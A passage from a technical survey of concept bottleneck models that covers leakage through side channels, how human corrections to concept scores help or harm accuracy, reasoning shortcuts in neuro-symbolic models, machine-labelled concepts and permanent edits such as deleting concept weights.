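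When a model's list of concepts is incomplete, leaky concept scores can carry the missing information, but correcting a score removes that information. To stay accurate after corrections, the model therefore needs a side channel that corrections don't overwrite. Researchers disagree about how much control users have over such a model.

### What a short concept list costs

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of model with the full bird and AwA2 animal concept lists, and with shorter lists selected from them at random. In the table, the hybrid and concept embedding models have side channels, but the ordinary bottleneck does not.

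| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Opaque model | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

With the short list, the ordinary bottleneck lost more than 14 percentage points of accuracy on birds and 11 on animals. The models with side channels lost at most about two points and stayed roughly as accurate as the opaque model, which doesn't use concepts.

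Missing information explains only part of the bottleneck's loss of accuracy. A simple classifier given the true values of the 22 bird attributes can name 85 percent of species correctly, yet Marcou and colleagues found that a hard bottleneck model with the same attributes named only 48 percent. The model predicts some attributes wrongly, and a short list has fewer other attributes to make up for each mistake. A side channel can therefore raise accuracy both by supplying information the list lacks and by compensating for errors in the listed concepts, but this compensation causes problems when a person corrects those errors.

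### How people intervene on hybrid and embedding models

Mahinpei and colleagues described hybrid models in 2021. A hybrid model adds a set of unnamed numbers, $z$, to the bottleneck. The network computes them from the image, and training doesn't require them to mean anything. The label predictor uses both parts:

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, z)$$

To intervene, a person overwrites a concept score in $\hat{c}$, and $z$ stays as it was.

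In a version of the earlier example with three equally common bird species, "red crown" is still the only concept, but a side channel records whether the bill is long. Species A has no red crown, while B and C both have one. All birds of species B have long bills, all birds of species C have short ones, and species A is evenly split. The crown separates A from the others and the bill separates B from C, so the model can identify every bird's species. If a user sets the crown score to 1 for a bird of species B, the model still predicts B because the side channel still records the long bill. Without a side channel, the same correction changed the prediction from B to C.

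Concept embedding models, which a team including Espinosa Zarlenga introduced in 2022, have no separate block of unnamed numbers. The extra information is in each concept's "present" and "absent" vectors, which the label predictor receives as a mixture:

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, c_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, c_i^{-}$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the concept's score, and $c_i^{+}$ and $c_i^{-}$ are the vectors for "present" and "absent". An intervention sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors.

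For a bird of species B, the "present" vector might be $(2, 1)$ and the "absent" vector $(-2, 1)$, where the first number represents the crown and the second represents the bill. With a score of 0.7, the mixture is $(0.8, 1)$. A user who confirms the red crown changes it to $(2, 1)$, so the correction affects only the first number. For a bird of species C, the confirmed vector would be $(2, -1)$. Real vectors need not separate crown and bill information this neatly.

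Neither design guarantees that corrections will affect the answer. The hybrid model's side channel could instead identify the species, making the crown score unnecessary to the label predictor. This seems to happen in practice. With 22 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that hybrid models with a small side channel responded to corrections, but a version with 500 unnamed numbers hardly did. Concept embedding models responded only if their training had included simulated corrections, which replaced each score with its true value a quarter of the time. With all 112 attributes as concepts, every leaky model responded, though some only slightly.

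### Two conditions for harmless leakage

Most researchers in the field treat leakage as a fault to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argued in June 2026 that this is a mistake when concepts are missing, because accuracy then requires some leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation.

Write $R$ for the part of the model's representation that interventions leave alone, such as the side channel of a hybrid model. Sufficiency means that $R$ supplies everything about the answer that the concepts lack:

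$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

In the bird example, someone who knows only the crown still lacks 0.67 bits of information about the species. Bill length supplies exactly that amount, so the side channel is sufficient.

Localisation means that each concept's own contribution to the answer stays in the part that interventions change. Let $\bar{C}_i$ be that part for concept $i$, $R_i$ the rest of the same concept's representation and $\hat{C}_{-i}$ the representations of all the other concepts. The condition is

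$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

The right-hand side is the information the true concept adds once the other concepts are known. In the bird example there are no other concepts, and the crown adds 0.92 bits. The left-hand side is the information the crown score adds once the side channel is known. If the side channel records only bill length, an accurate crown score still adds 0.92 bits, so localisation holds. If the side channel identifies the species, the score adds nothing, so localisation fails even though this side channel is just as sufficient.

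To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It measures the error in the answer after every concept takes its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \sum_i L_Y\big(f(g(x_i \mid C := c_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $g(x_i \mid C := c_i)$ is the representation of image $i$ with all its concepts corrected. Using it takes only one extra run of the label predictor, and adding it to a concept embedding model lengthened training by about 10 percent. Marcou and colleagues used the same idea to make their model respond to corrections despite its 500 unnamed variables.

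The link to sufficiency is a short calculation. With the usual log loss, the best label predictor's average loss after full correction equals the remaining uncertainty about the answer:

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can reduce the loss only by increasing the second term, the information that the side channel adds to the concepts. This assumes that corrections change only the concept part and that the label predictor can represent the best rule.

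The link to localisation is much weaker. A side channel that identifies the species also reduces this loss to zero, even though it makes the crown score useless. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that networks tend to learn the simplest rule that works. During training with this loss, the label predictor already receives the true concept values, and using them should be simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere. The paper presents this as a hypothesis. The same loss made even an opaque network respond to concept corrections, which supports it.

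### The bird test with 22 concepts

In the main test of the idea, Espinosa Zarlenga used the new loss to train a hybrid model with 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed numbers, the design that had barely responded to corrections before. The test compared this model with an independently trained bottleneck, which has little chance to exploit leakage.

| | Hybrid with the new loss | Independent bottleneck |
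|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy before corrections | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score quality | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The second row gives the probability that the model scores a photograph with an attribute higher than one without it. The hybrid was much more accurate than the bottleneck and predicted the concepts almost as well. It also responded to corrections, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the bottleneck was after all 22.

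Both models had linear label predictors, so Espinosa Zarlenga could also compare which inputs they relied on by listing the five with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's five were also among the bottleneck's five. Two bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, so the hybrid was about as similar to a bottleneck as another bottleneck would be. A hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a strong sign that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as one that most researchers would call interpretable.

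The evidence on accuracy and corrections is convincing, but the comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it appears. A concept score lies between 0 and 1, whereas an unnamed number has no fixed range, so it can be large enough to have a large effect even with a small weight. Many small effects can also add up. If five concepts could each move a species' score by 2 points and 500 unnamed numbers could each move it by 0.1, the five largest effects would all belong to concepts, but those concepts could move the score by only 10 points in total, while the side channel could move it by 50. The hybrid is also 26 points more accurate than the bottleneck although its concept scores are no better, so much of the information it uses must come from outside the named concepts. A user who reads the five largest weights learns which concepts matter most, but not how much of the answer comes from concepts.

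Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a bottleneck without leakage can't fully explain the task when concepts are missing. The second point is true, but the concepts in such a bottleneck still account for the model's answers, including the wrong ones, and someone who wants to correct the model needs to know what produced those answers.

The results were similar on four other datasets, including the animals with nine concepts. Another was SUN, which covers 717 kinds of scene with only about 20 photographs of each. A side channel can memorise so few examples, so Espinosa Zarlenga switched off a random 75 percent of it at each training step. On the animals, the new loss also made joint bottlenecks without a side channel more accurate than independent ones at first. The joint bottlenecks became less accurate as a program corrected their concepts,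 because the corrections erased the leaked information.

### A side channel that compensates for errors

In October 2026 Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed that corrections can do harm even when sufficiency and localisation hold.

Suppose a model only has to report whether a concept is present, and it is present in half of cases. The model's concept score is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and its side channel indicates which cases those are. The label predictor learns to reverse the score in those cases, so the model's answer is always right. If someone then corrects every score but leaves the side channel unchanged, the predictor still reverses the score in those cases, and the model's answer is wrong 10 percent of the time.

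| Share of cases | Right answer | Score | Side channel | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Present | 1 | Score is right | Present | Present |
| 45% | Absent | 0 | Score is right | Absent | Absent |
| 5% | Present | 0 | Score is wrong | Present | Absent |
| 5% | Absent | 1 | Score is wrong | Absent | Present |

Correcting a score doesn't change the side channel, so in the last two rows the label predictor reverses a score that is now correct. Every correction that changed a score made the answer wrong, and accuracy fell from 100 to 90 percent.

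Sufficiency and localisation both hold exactly here. Sufficiency holds trivially because the concept determines the answer, so the side channel adds nothing to it. Localisation holds because, given the side channel, the score still provides one full bit of information, the same as the true concept.

A real side channel is unlikely to record errors this cleanly, but it could come close. Suppose an x-ray model tends to miss bone spurs in blurred images. Its side channel might encode the blur, and the label predictor might learn to raise the severity grade for blurred images to make up for the missed spurs. If a radiologist then corrects the model by marking a missed spur as present, the model counts that spur twice in the grade.

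Training with $L_{\text{int}}$ would penalize the model in the table, because its answers are wrong in 10 percent of cases after full correction. But the label predictor can't be right both before and after correction. When the side channel is at "wrong", a score of 1 means "absent" if it came from the model and "present" if it came from a person, and the input doesn't include the score's source. Training would have to weaken the record of errors, which would reduce accuracy before correction.

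Another remedy is to update the side channel when someone corrects a concept, as Marcou and colleagues do. Their method relies on the side channel's unnamed variables changing with the concepts within a single image. They acknowledge that the two may vary together only across images, because both depend on what an image shows. In that case, correcting a concept barely changes the side channel.

### How much the theorem proves

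The theorem by Verghese and colleagues covers a case with a missing concept. The named concept $C$ and the missing one $U$ are both 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is

$$Y = C + bU$$

where $b$ is a constant greater than 1. The model's score for $C$ is wrong with probability $p$. The side channel is 1 when the score differs from $U$ and 0 when they match, so the label predictor can work out $U$ by comparing the score with the side channel.

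If $b = 10$ and $C$ and $U$ are both 1, the right answer is 11. Suppose the model wrongly gives $C$ a score of 0. The side channel is then 1 because the score differs from $U$, so the label predictor correctly infers that $U$ is 1 and outputs $0 + 10 = 10$, which is off by 1. When a user corrects the score to 1, the side channel stays at 1. The label predictor still infers that $U$ differs from the score, which now makes $U$ 0, and outputs $1 + 0 = 1$, which is off by 10.

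Before corrections, the expected squared error is $p$. Afterwards it is $b^2 p$. The harm is therefore

$$(b^2 - 1)\,p$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $b = 10$, the expected squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly, and the side channel falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits out of 1. A smaller $p$ narrows that gap further, and a large enough $b$ makes the harm arbitrarily large.

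The proof is sound, but the "arbitrarily large" harm depends on measuring errors by their size. The model is wrong equally often before and after correction, and only the size of the error grows. When the answer is a category and the scores are 0 or 1, correcting concepts can't lower accuracy by more than the share of cases in which at least one concept was wrong.

The theorem also contradicts the earlier paper less than it appears to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the representation can guarantee a good response to corrections, because the response also depends on the label predictor. The two conditions only make it possible to train a model that is both accurate and correctable. Experiments are needed to show whether models trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ respond well.

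### Correcting some concepts and leaving others

$L_{\text{int}}$ measures the error in the model's answer after all concepts have been set to their true values, and the ordinary task loss measures it before any corrections. Neither covers the partial corrections that people usually make. With 50 concepts, there are $2^{50}$ (about a quadrillion) possible sets of corrected concepts.

Verghese and colleagues add a "monotonic" loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse. If $\ell_S$ is the task loss after correcting the concepts in $S$, the penalty for correcting concept $i$ next is

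$$\max(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\ 0)$$

Suppose the loss is 0.50 before any corrections, and three corrections take it to 0.56, then 0.48, then 0.40. Full correction lowers the loss, so $L_{\text{int}}$ does not flag a problem. The monotonic loss adds a penalty of 0.06 for the increase at the first step. Checking every step is infeasible, so training samples five at random for each batch of images. The penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept scores, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

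A first experiment used artificial data with five named concepts, few enough to test all 120 orders of correction, and between two and 15 missing ones. With neither extra loss, 84 percent of the orders passed through a harmful stage, where the average loss was higher than with no corrections. With $L_{\text{int}}$ alone, correcting all five concepts helped, but harm remained at intermediate stages. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the worst intermediate harm by up to 99.7 percent. The monotonic loss alone did less to prevent harm from full correction.

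The bird experiment used 80 different lists of 50 attributes, with a side channel of 32 unnamed numbers. The labels described individual photographs, so a correction couldn't reveal the species as it does in the standard bird test. For each list, Verghese and colleagues trained one model without the extra losses, one with only $L_{\text{int}}$ and one with both losses, then tried 512 random orders of correction.

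| Training | Species accuracy | Worst harm at an intermediate stage | Orders with a harmful stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With $L_{\text{int}}$ | 78.2% | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| With both losses | 78.1% | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

The percentages of harmful orders are high, but the average harm is tiny. Verghese and colleagues count a stage as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001. The largest rise in the table, 0.0054, is like lowering the probability of the right species from 50 to 49.7 percent. Because these are averages over all the test photographs, large benefits in some cases could cancel out large harm in others.

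Correcting all 50 attributes also brought little or no benefit. In models trained with $L_{\text{int}}$, it reduced the average loss by only 0.0019, which is like raising a probability from 50 to 50.1 percent. In models trained without either extra loss, it increased the average loss by 0.0198. The crowdworkers' noisy labels may be partly responsible, since changing an attribute to a wrong value shouldn't help.

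The monotonic loss can't fix this, because it is zero for a label predictor that ignores the concepts. A model can therefore score low on intervention harm even if it can't be controlled through its concepts, so designers need to report how much corrections help as well as how often they hurt.

The extra losses also made the concept scores less accurate. The mean squared error was 0.141 without them, 0.156 with $L_{\text{int}}$, and 0.146 with both. In Espinosa Zarlenga's test the concept scores had stayed almost as good, so the effect seems to vary with the setup.

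Verghese and colleagues point out that random orders may not match those that people or selection rules would choose. Some intermediate stages are also implausible, for example when a corrected attribute contradicts a related one that is still uncorrected. Training on such stages may prepare a model for combinations that users rarely create.

### When the images change

All of these tests used new images of the same kind as the training images. In 2025 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested corrections on images with added noise, in which random black and white specks replaced up to 10 percent of the image. A person can still recognise a bird in such a picture, and a radiologist can often read a grainy x-ray, so human corrections ought to be especially useful for noisy images.

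The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with a residual post-hoc model. The post-hoc model computes concept scores from the features of an already trained network and has a side channel that adds its own prediction from the same features. Both models used all 112 bird attributes.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Noisy, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
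| Ordinary bottleneck | 71.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Residual post-hoc | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Noise made both models much less accurate when no concepts were corrected. Correcting all the concepts fully restored the bottleneck's accuracy, because its label predictor then receives the same values whether the image is noisy or clean. The post-hoc model recovered only partly, because the noise still affected its answer through the side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, and it also affects concept embedding models. With every concept corrected, one such model reached 91 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but only 75 percent on noisy ones, while an ordinary bottleneck reached 89 percent on both.

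In the 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga mentions this problem but doesn't try to answer it. He accepts that safety concerns are legitimate, and argues that networks in general, not just concept models, tend to rely on misleading shortcuts. That is fair for the uncorrected predictions, which collapsed in both models, but it doesn't explain the last column of the table, where only the model with a side channel failed to recover. Sufficiency and localisation describe the information in one distribution of data, so a model can meet both conditions in testing and stop meeting them when the images change.

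Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for such cases. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only those concepts and not the image. A model that falls below this level would be more accurate if it ignored its side channel.

Their own design, MixCEM, tries to do that automatically. Each concept has a "present" and an "absent" vector that are the same for every image, and the network adds an image-specific part to each:

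$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar{c}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

Here $\bar{c}_i^{\pm}$ is the fixed vector, $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ is the image-specific part and $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the uncertainty of the concept score in bits. The model keeps 92 percent of the image-specific part when the score is 0.99, 53 percent when it is 0.9 and none when it is 0.5. Noisy images tended to produce less certain scores, so the model kept less of their image-specific part. Training also includes a loss on label predictions made from only the fixed vectors and true concepts, which prepares the label predictor to work without the side channel.

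Correcting all nine animal concepts brought MixCEM to 98 percent accuracy on clean images and 84 percent on noisy ones. The nine true values alone allow an accuracy of about 76 percent, so the side channel still helped on the noisy images. MixCEM generally met the minimum standard, except on CIFAR-10 and for part of the curve on CelebA, where the concept labels are unreliable. MixCEM helped much less when no concepts were corrected. With 22 bird concepts and noise in 5 percent of the pixels, it named the correct species 30 percent of the time and a concept embedding model 24 percent, compared with about 74 percent for both on clean images.

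The method depends on the model becoming less certain when its input changes. Noise has that effect, but a network can also make wrong predictions with high confidence on unfamiliar images. If a hospital bought a new x-ray machine and the model still scored bone spurs with high confidence, the image-specific part would pass through almost unchanged, including any information it contained about the machine.

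## Whether a concept means what its label says

Setting "wing colour" to black gives a person control over wing colour only if the variable tracks wing colour. A leaky variable tracks its concept but carries extra information. A variable can also track the wrong thing, such as head colour. Rounding its score to 0 or 1 removes any information leaked through intermediate values, but the score still depends on head colour.

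A variable can have different meanings in the two halves of a model. In an independently trained bottleneck, the label predictor learned from true wing colours, so overwriting the wing-colour score has the right effect even if the first half computed it from the head. The score will still be wrong for any bird whose head and wings don't match in the usual way, and a person who trusts it won't know to correct it. If a model had no concept labels in training, both halves can learn the same wrong meaning, and then editing the variable won't have the effect its label suggests.

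### Concepts that depend on the wrong part of the image

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined bird models with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. In photographs where the models had predicted the concept correctly, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" from three saliency methods all missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that models could predict a concept such as bill length when the bill was not visible.

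Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that saliency methods may not suit concept models, so saliency maps are weak evidence on their own. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) changed the images instead of relying on these maps. They call the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine a concept its local region. A model respects locality if pixels outside that region don't affect the concept's score.

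Their first images were artificial, with a triangle or a square at each of up to eight positions. The shapes were independent, so the left one gave no clue about the right one. After full training, the models got every concept right. Raman and colleagues then searched for the change outside a concept's region that moved its score furthest:

$$\max_{x'} \left| g(x')_j - g(x)_j \right|$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is an altered image that matches it inside the region of concept $j$, and $g(\cdot)_j$ is that concept's score. The largest change in score, averaged over concepts, was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. But this search finds contrived patterns that ordinary photographs don't contain, so it shows that a score can depend on pixels outside the concept's region, not that it usually does.

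Covering part of a photograph is a more realistic test. Raman and colleagues blacked out either the part a concept refers to or an unrelated part, and measured how much the concept's score changed. They used the bird photographs and COCO, a set of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls.

| Model and data | Change when its own part is covered | Change when an unrelated part is covered |
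|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Concept embedding, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding, everyday scenes | 0.024 | 0.020 |

Some of these changes should be small, because most of the 112 attributes are absent from any given bird, and covering a tail that isn't red gives the model no reason to predict a red one. But that doesn't explain why covering an unrelated part had almost the same effect as covering the relevant one. In one photograph, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after the tail was covered.

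A likely cause is the species-level labels, which reward a model for reporting the usual tail colour even when the tail is hidden. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found a similar problem with chest x-rays. Models trained on class-level labels used nearly the same pixels for every concept, while some of the other models tested used different pixels for different concepts.

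Even accurate labels for each photograph may not be enough if concepts usually occur together. Raman and colleagues give a bound on how well a model can predict a concept without looking at it. Suppose $s$ other concepts serve as clues, each occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of images, and each predicts the target concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

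$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

With ten clues that each occur in 30 percent of images and are 98 percent reliable, the bound is $0.02 + 0.7^{10} = 0.048$. The second term assumes the clues are independent, which plumage colours are not, so the bound is too low for birds. A model can still score above 95 percent on "black tail" without using the tail.

When Raman and colleagues included more combinations of concepts in the training data, a concept's scores varied less between images that shared the same true value for that concept. They also tried stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial images, but none of these solved the problem without reducing accuracy.

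A model with concept accuracy near 90 percent can also depend heavily on the background of a photograph. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) removed the backgrounds from bird photographs and retested an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Concept accuracy fell from 90.8 to 85.3 percent, which is about six more mistakes per photograph with 112 attributes, and species accuracy fell from 65 to 36 percent. These figures come from a single training run, and some of the drop may occur because the model is not used to birds on blank backgrounds.

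### Right answers from wrong concepts

The bird models had concept labels, but some models learn without them, using only the right answers and rules that a designer supplies. In these neuro-symbolic models, a neural network computes the concepts, and these fixed rules turn them into an answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a failure called a reasoning shortcut, in which such a model gets the answers right with the wrong concepts.

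One example is a network that adds two handwritten digits. The rule of addition is built in, but the network has to learn which digit each image shows. The training data contain only two sums, $4 + 5 = 9$ and $3 + 2 = 5$.

| Digit in the image | Intended value | Shortcut value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The shortcut gives $3 + 6 = 9$ and $1 + 4 = 5$. Both answers are right, so training does not favor the intended values. On a new pair, such as a 2 and a 4, the model outputs 7 instead of 6.

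Correcting a concept can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a user sees that the model has read the 4 in the first pair as a 3, and corrects it. The model now computes $4 + 6 = 10$, and the answer is right again only once the user corrects the other digit too. This is not leakage, since each variable holds a single whole number.

Marconato and colleagues also describe a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A model that confuses the two still stops at the right times. But if someone adapts it for an ambulance by adding a rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road, because the concept labeled "red light" can also be active for pedestrians.

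### When shortcuts are impossible

The two sums in the digit example can't determine four unknown values. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a larger case with four equations and five unknowns, where trained models often learned an unintended solution. In the digit example, two more sums are enough to determine every value. If the data include $5 + 5 = 10$, the digit 5 must have the value 5, which fixes the 4. Adding $5 + 3 = 8$ fixes the 3 and then the 2.

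The general test counts the alternatives. Let $\alpha$ be a map from the true concepts $g$ to the ones the model reports, and let $\beta^*$ be the rules that turn concepts into answers. The number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\left\{\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\right\} - 1$$

The sum counts every map the network could learn that keeps all the training answers correct, and the $-1$ removes the intended one. If the result is zero, a model that fits the data perfectly must have learned the right concepts. The proof assumes that the image always determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the model can't become more confident in an answer by spreading probability across concepts that imply different answers.

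A designer can reduce the number of maps that fit the data by making the rules more specific, collecting more combinations of concepts, changing what training rewards, or restricting what the network can learn. Restricting the network can reduce the number greatly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives a formula for digit addition when the data contain all 100 pairs. If the network processes both digits together, about $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ maps fit the data. If the same network reads each digit separately, only the intended map fits, because the network must give two copies of a digit $c$ the same value, and those values must add up to $2c$.

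Separate processing doesn't always work. When the task is to tell whether two binary digits differ, it reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to one, in which the model reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. It is also hard to apply to a photograph of a street, where someone must first separate the pedestrians from the traffic lights.

Counting by hand is impractical for larger tasks, but software can estimate the number before anyone trains a model. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) offers an algorithm that checks whether the rules allow only the intended concepts. It also proves that, for this to hold, swapping two concept values must never turn one valid map into another. Meeting this simpler condition alone doesn't rule out shortcuts.

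A concept bottleneck usually learns its label predictor instead of using fixed rules, which leaves more room for error. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the model reports whether the sum of two digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts under fixed rules and about 100,000 when the model also learns the rules. A bottleneck trained without concept labels on digits from 0 to 9 scored 0.90 out of 1 on the answers and 0.09 on the concepts. On ordinary addition, where reading each digit separately prevents shortcuts, it scored 0.98 on the answers and 0.99 on the concepts.

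They then left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second, and tested the model on those pairs.

| Extra training | Score on familiar pairs | Score on the missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True rules for the label predictor | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A model can get the familiar pairs right by replacing each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, then subtracting the second from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, this gives −1, which is not a valid answer. The third row is the most relevant to control because the model had been taught what every digit was, yet its label predictor still learned a rule that failed on new combinations. A user who enters the right digits would still be relying on that rule.

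As a partial safeguard, Marconato and colleagues suggest that designers who can't rule out shortcuts train several models that all answer correctly and compare their concepts. Where a concept differs between models, the data don't determine what it means, and users should be wary of editing it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

### Concepts that a machine wrote and labelled

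Human labels are expensive, so many designers now get both the concepts and the labels from other models. Oikarinen and colleagues set out an influential recipe in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) that doesn't require anyone to check which images show which concepts. A language model lists concepts that help to identify each class, and a filter drops duplicates and phrases too close to the class name. CLIP then rates how well each remaining phrase matches each training image. A new layer learns to reproduce those ratings from the features of an existing image network, and a linear predictor learns to predict the class from the layer's scores.

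These models are no better at using the right part of the image. Raman and colleagues repeated the masking test on a label-free bird model, and the scores changed by 0.053 when they covered the relevant part and by 0.052 when they covered an unrelated part.

A more basic problem is that the words may hardly matter. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) starts from the finding that a random set of concepts can be about as accurate as the best models of this kind. Simple algebra explains why. Suppose an image network produces two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the right answer depends only on $z_1$. Two irrelevant words, "Tuesday" and "granite", happen to have the scores

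$$c_1 = z_1 + z_2 \qquad c_2 = z_1 - z_2$$

The label predictor can recover $z_1$ exactly as $(c_1 + c_2)/2$. It can also recover 500 features from the scores of 500 random words, provided that no word's score is a linear combination of the others. In that case, the concept layer just re-expresses the network's features, and an opaque linear classifier could make the same predictions. According to Huang and colleagues, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also found that accuracy can stay high with irrelevant concepts when the calculation is linear.

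Such a model passes several of the usual tests, since its answers are accurate and come entirely from named variables, and anyone can calculate what an edit will do. But raising the "Tuesday" variable has an effect unrelated to Tuesdays.

*VLG-CBM* addresses this by limiting how many concepts each answer may use, for example to an average of five. In the small example, a limit of one would let the label predictor use only a multiple of $z_1 + z_2$ or of $z_1 - z_2$, neither of which equals $z_1$. Random words lose most of their value under a tight limit, but a concept that separates the classes remains useful. The limit also keeps the list of concepts short enough for users to read. Kalampalikis and colleagues get a similar effect by choosing by hand which concepts may be linked to which answers.

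Limiting the number of concepts makes accuracy a better test of whether the concepts are useful, but it can't show that their labels are right. If the concept labelled "granite" happened to have the score $z_1$, it would pass the strictest limit with perfect accuracy. *VLG-CBM* checks the labels separately, using an object detector to look for each proposed feature in the image. However, De Santis and colleagues found that this kind of labelling still depends on the image's class.

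Debole and colleagues tested machine-made labels in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). They found that these labels can differ considerably from expert labels, depending on the task, and that concept accuracy did not reliably predict other measures of concept quality. Marconato and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that large pretrained models can miss even basic visual concepts. They also expect pretraining to help with simple properties such as colour and shape, since a model needs these to match huge numbers of images with captions. Machine labels are therefore more plausible for a concept like "red crown" than for one like "bone spur".

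### Correcting a concept nobody has labelled

With human labels, a correct intervention sets a concept to the value that a competent person would give it. Without them, the standard is unclear. If a program simulates corrections using values from CLIP, a rising intervention curve shows that the model's predictions improve when its concepts are set to CLIP's values. A person looking at the same bird may correctly enter the opposite value for "striped chest", but the label predictor has learned only how CLIP's values for that concept relate to the class.

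Researchers sometimes assign meanings after training by matching each learned variable to the human label it fits best. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that this works only if each variable corresponds to a single true concept. Renaming the variables repairs a model that has swapped 4 and 8 throughout, but it can't recover the digits from a model that has learned only odd and even.

A correction is right in the ordinary sense only if people agree that the property is present and the label predictor treats the new value as that property. Testing this requires at least a sample of images that people have labelled, including some where the property appears without the features that usually accompany it, such as a striped chest on a species that normally has a plain one. A small team could test 112 bird attributes this way, but could hardly test all 33,732 concepts in a library like the one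 Guide Labs built for its language model.

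## Permanent edits: removing a concept or a prototype

Every intervention so far has changed the model's answer to one input. If an x-ray model keeps mistaking the same artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist has to correct it again for each patient. A permanent edit changes the model itself, so it applies to all later inputs. People usually make one because the model relies on something irrelevant, such as the background of a photograph. Deleting a concept is simple, but other concepts may carry the same information.

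### Deleting a concept's weight

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to add a concept layer to a network that someone has already trained. The network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x)$. For each concept, the researchers took 50 pairs of images with and without it and fitted a boundary between the two groups. The direction perpendicular to that boundary is the concept's vector, $c_i$, and the concept's score measures how far the image lies in that direction:

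$$s_i(x) = \frac{\langle f(x), c_i \rangle}{\|c_i\|^2}$$

CLIP can also compute the vectors from the concepts' names. A linear label predictor then gives each concept a weight for each class, and anyone can read or change those weights.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested such changes on MetaShift, a set of photographs sorted by what else appears in them. In one of ten tests, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, but the test photographs of tables did not. The simplest edit sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero.

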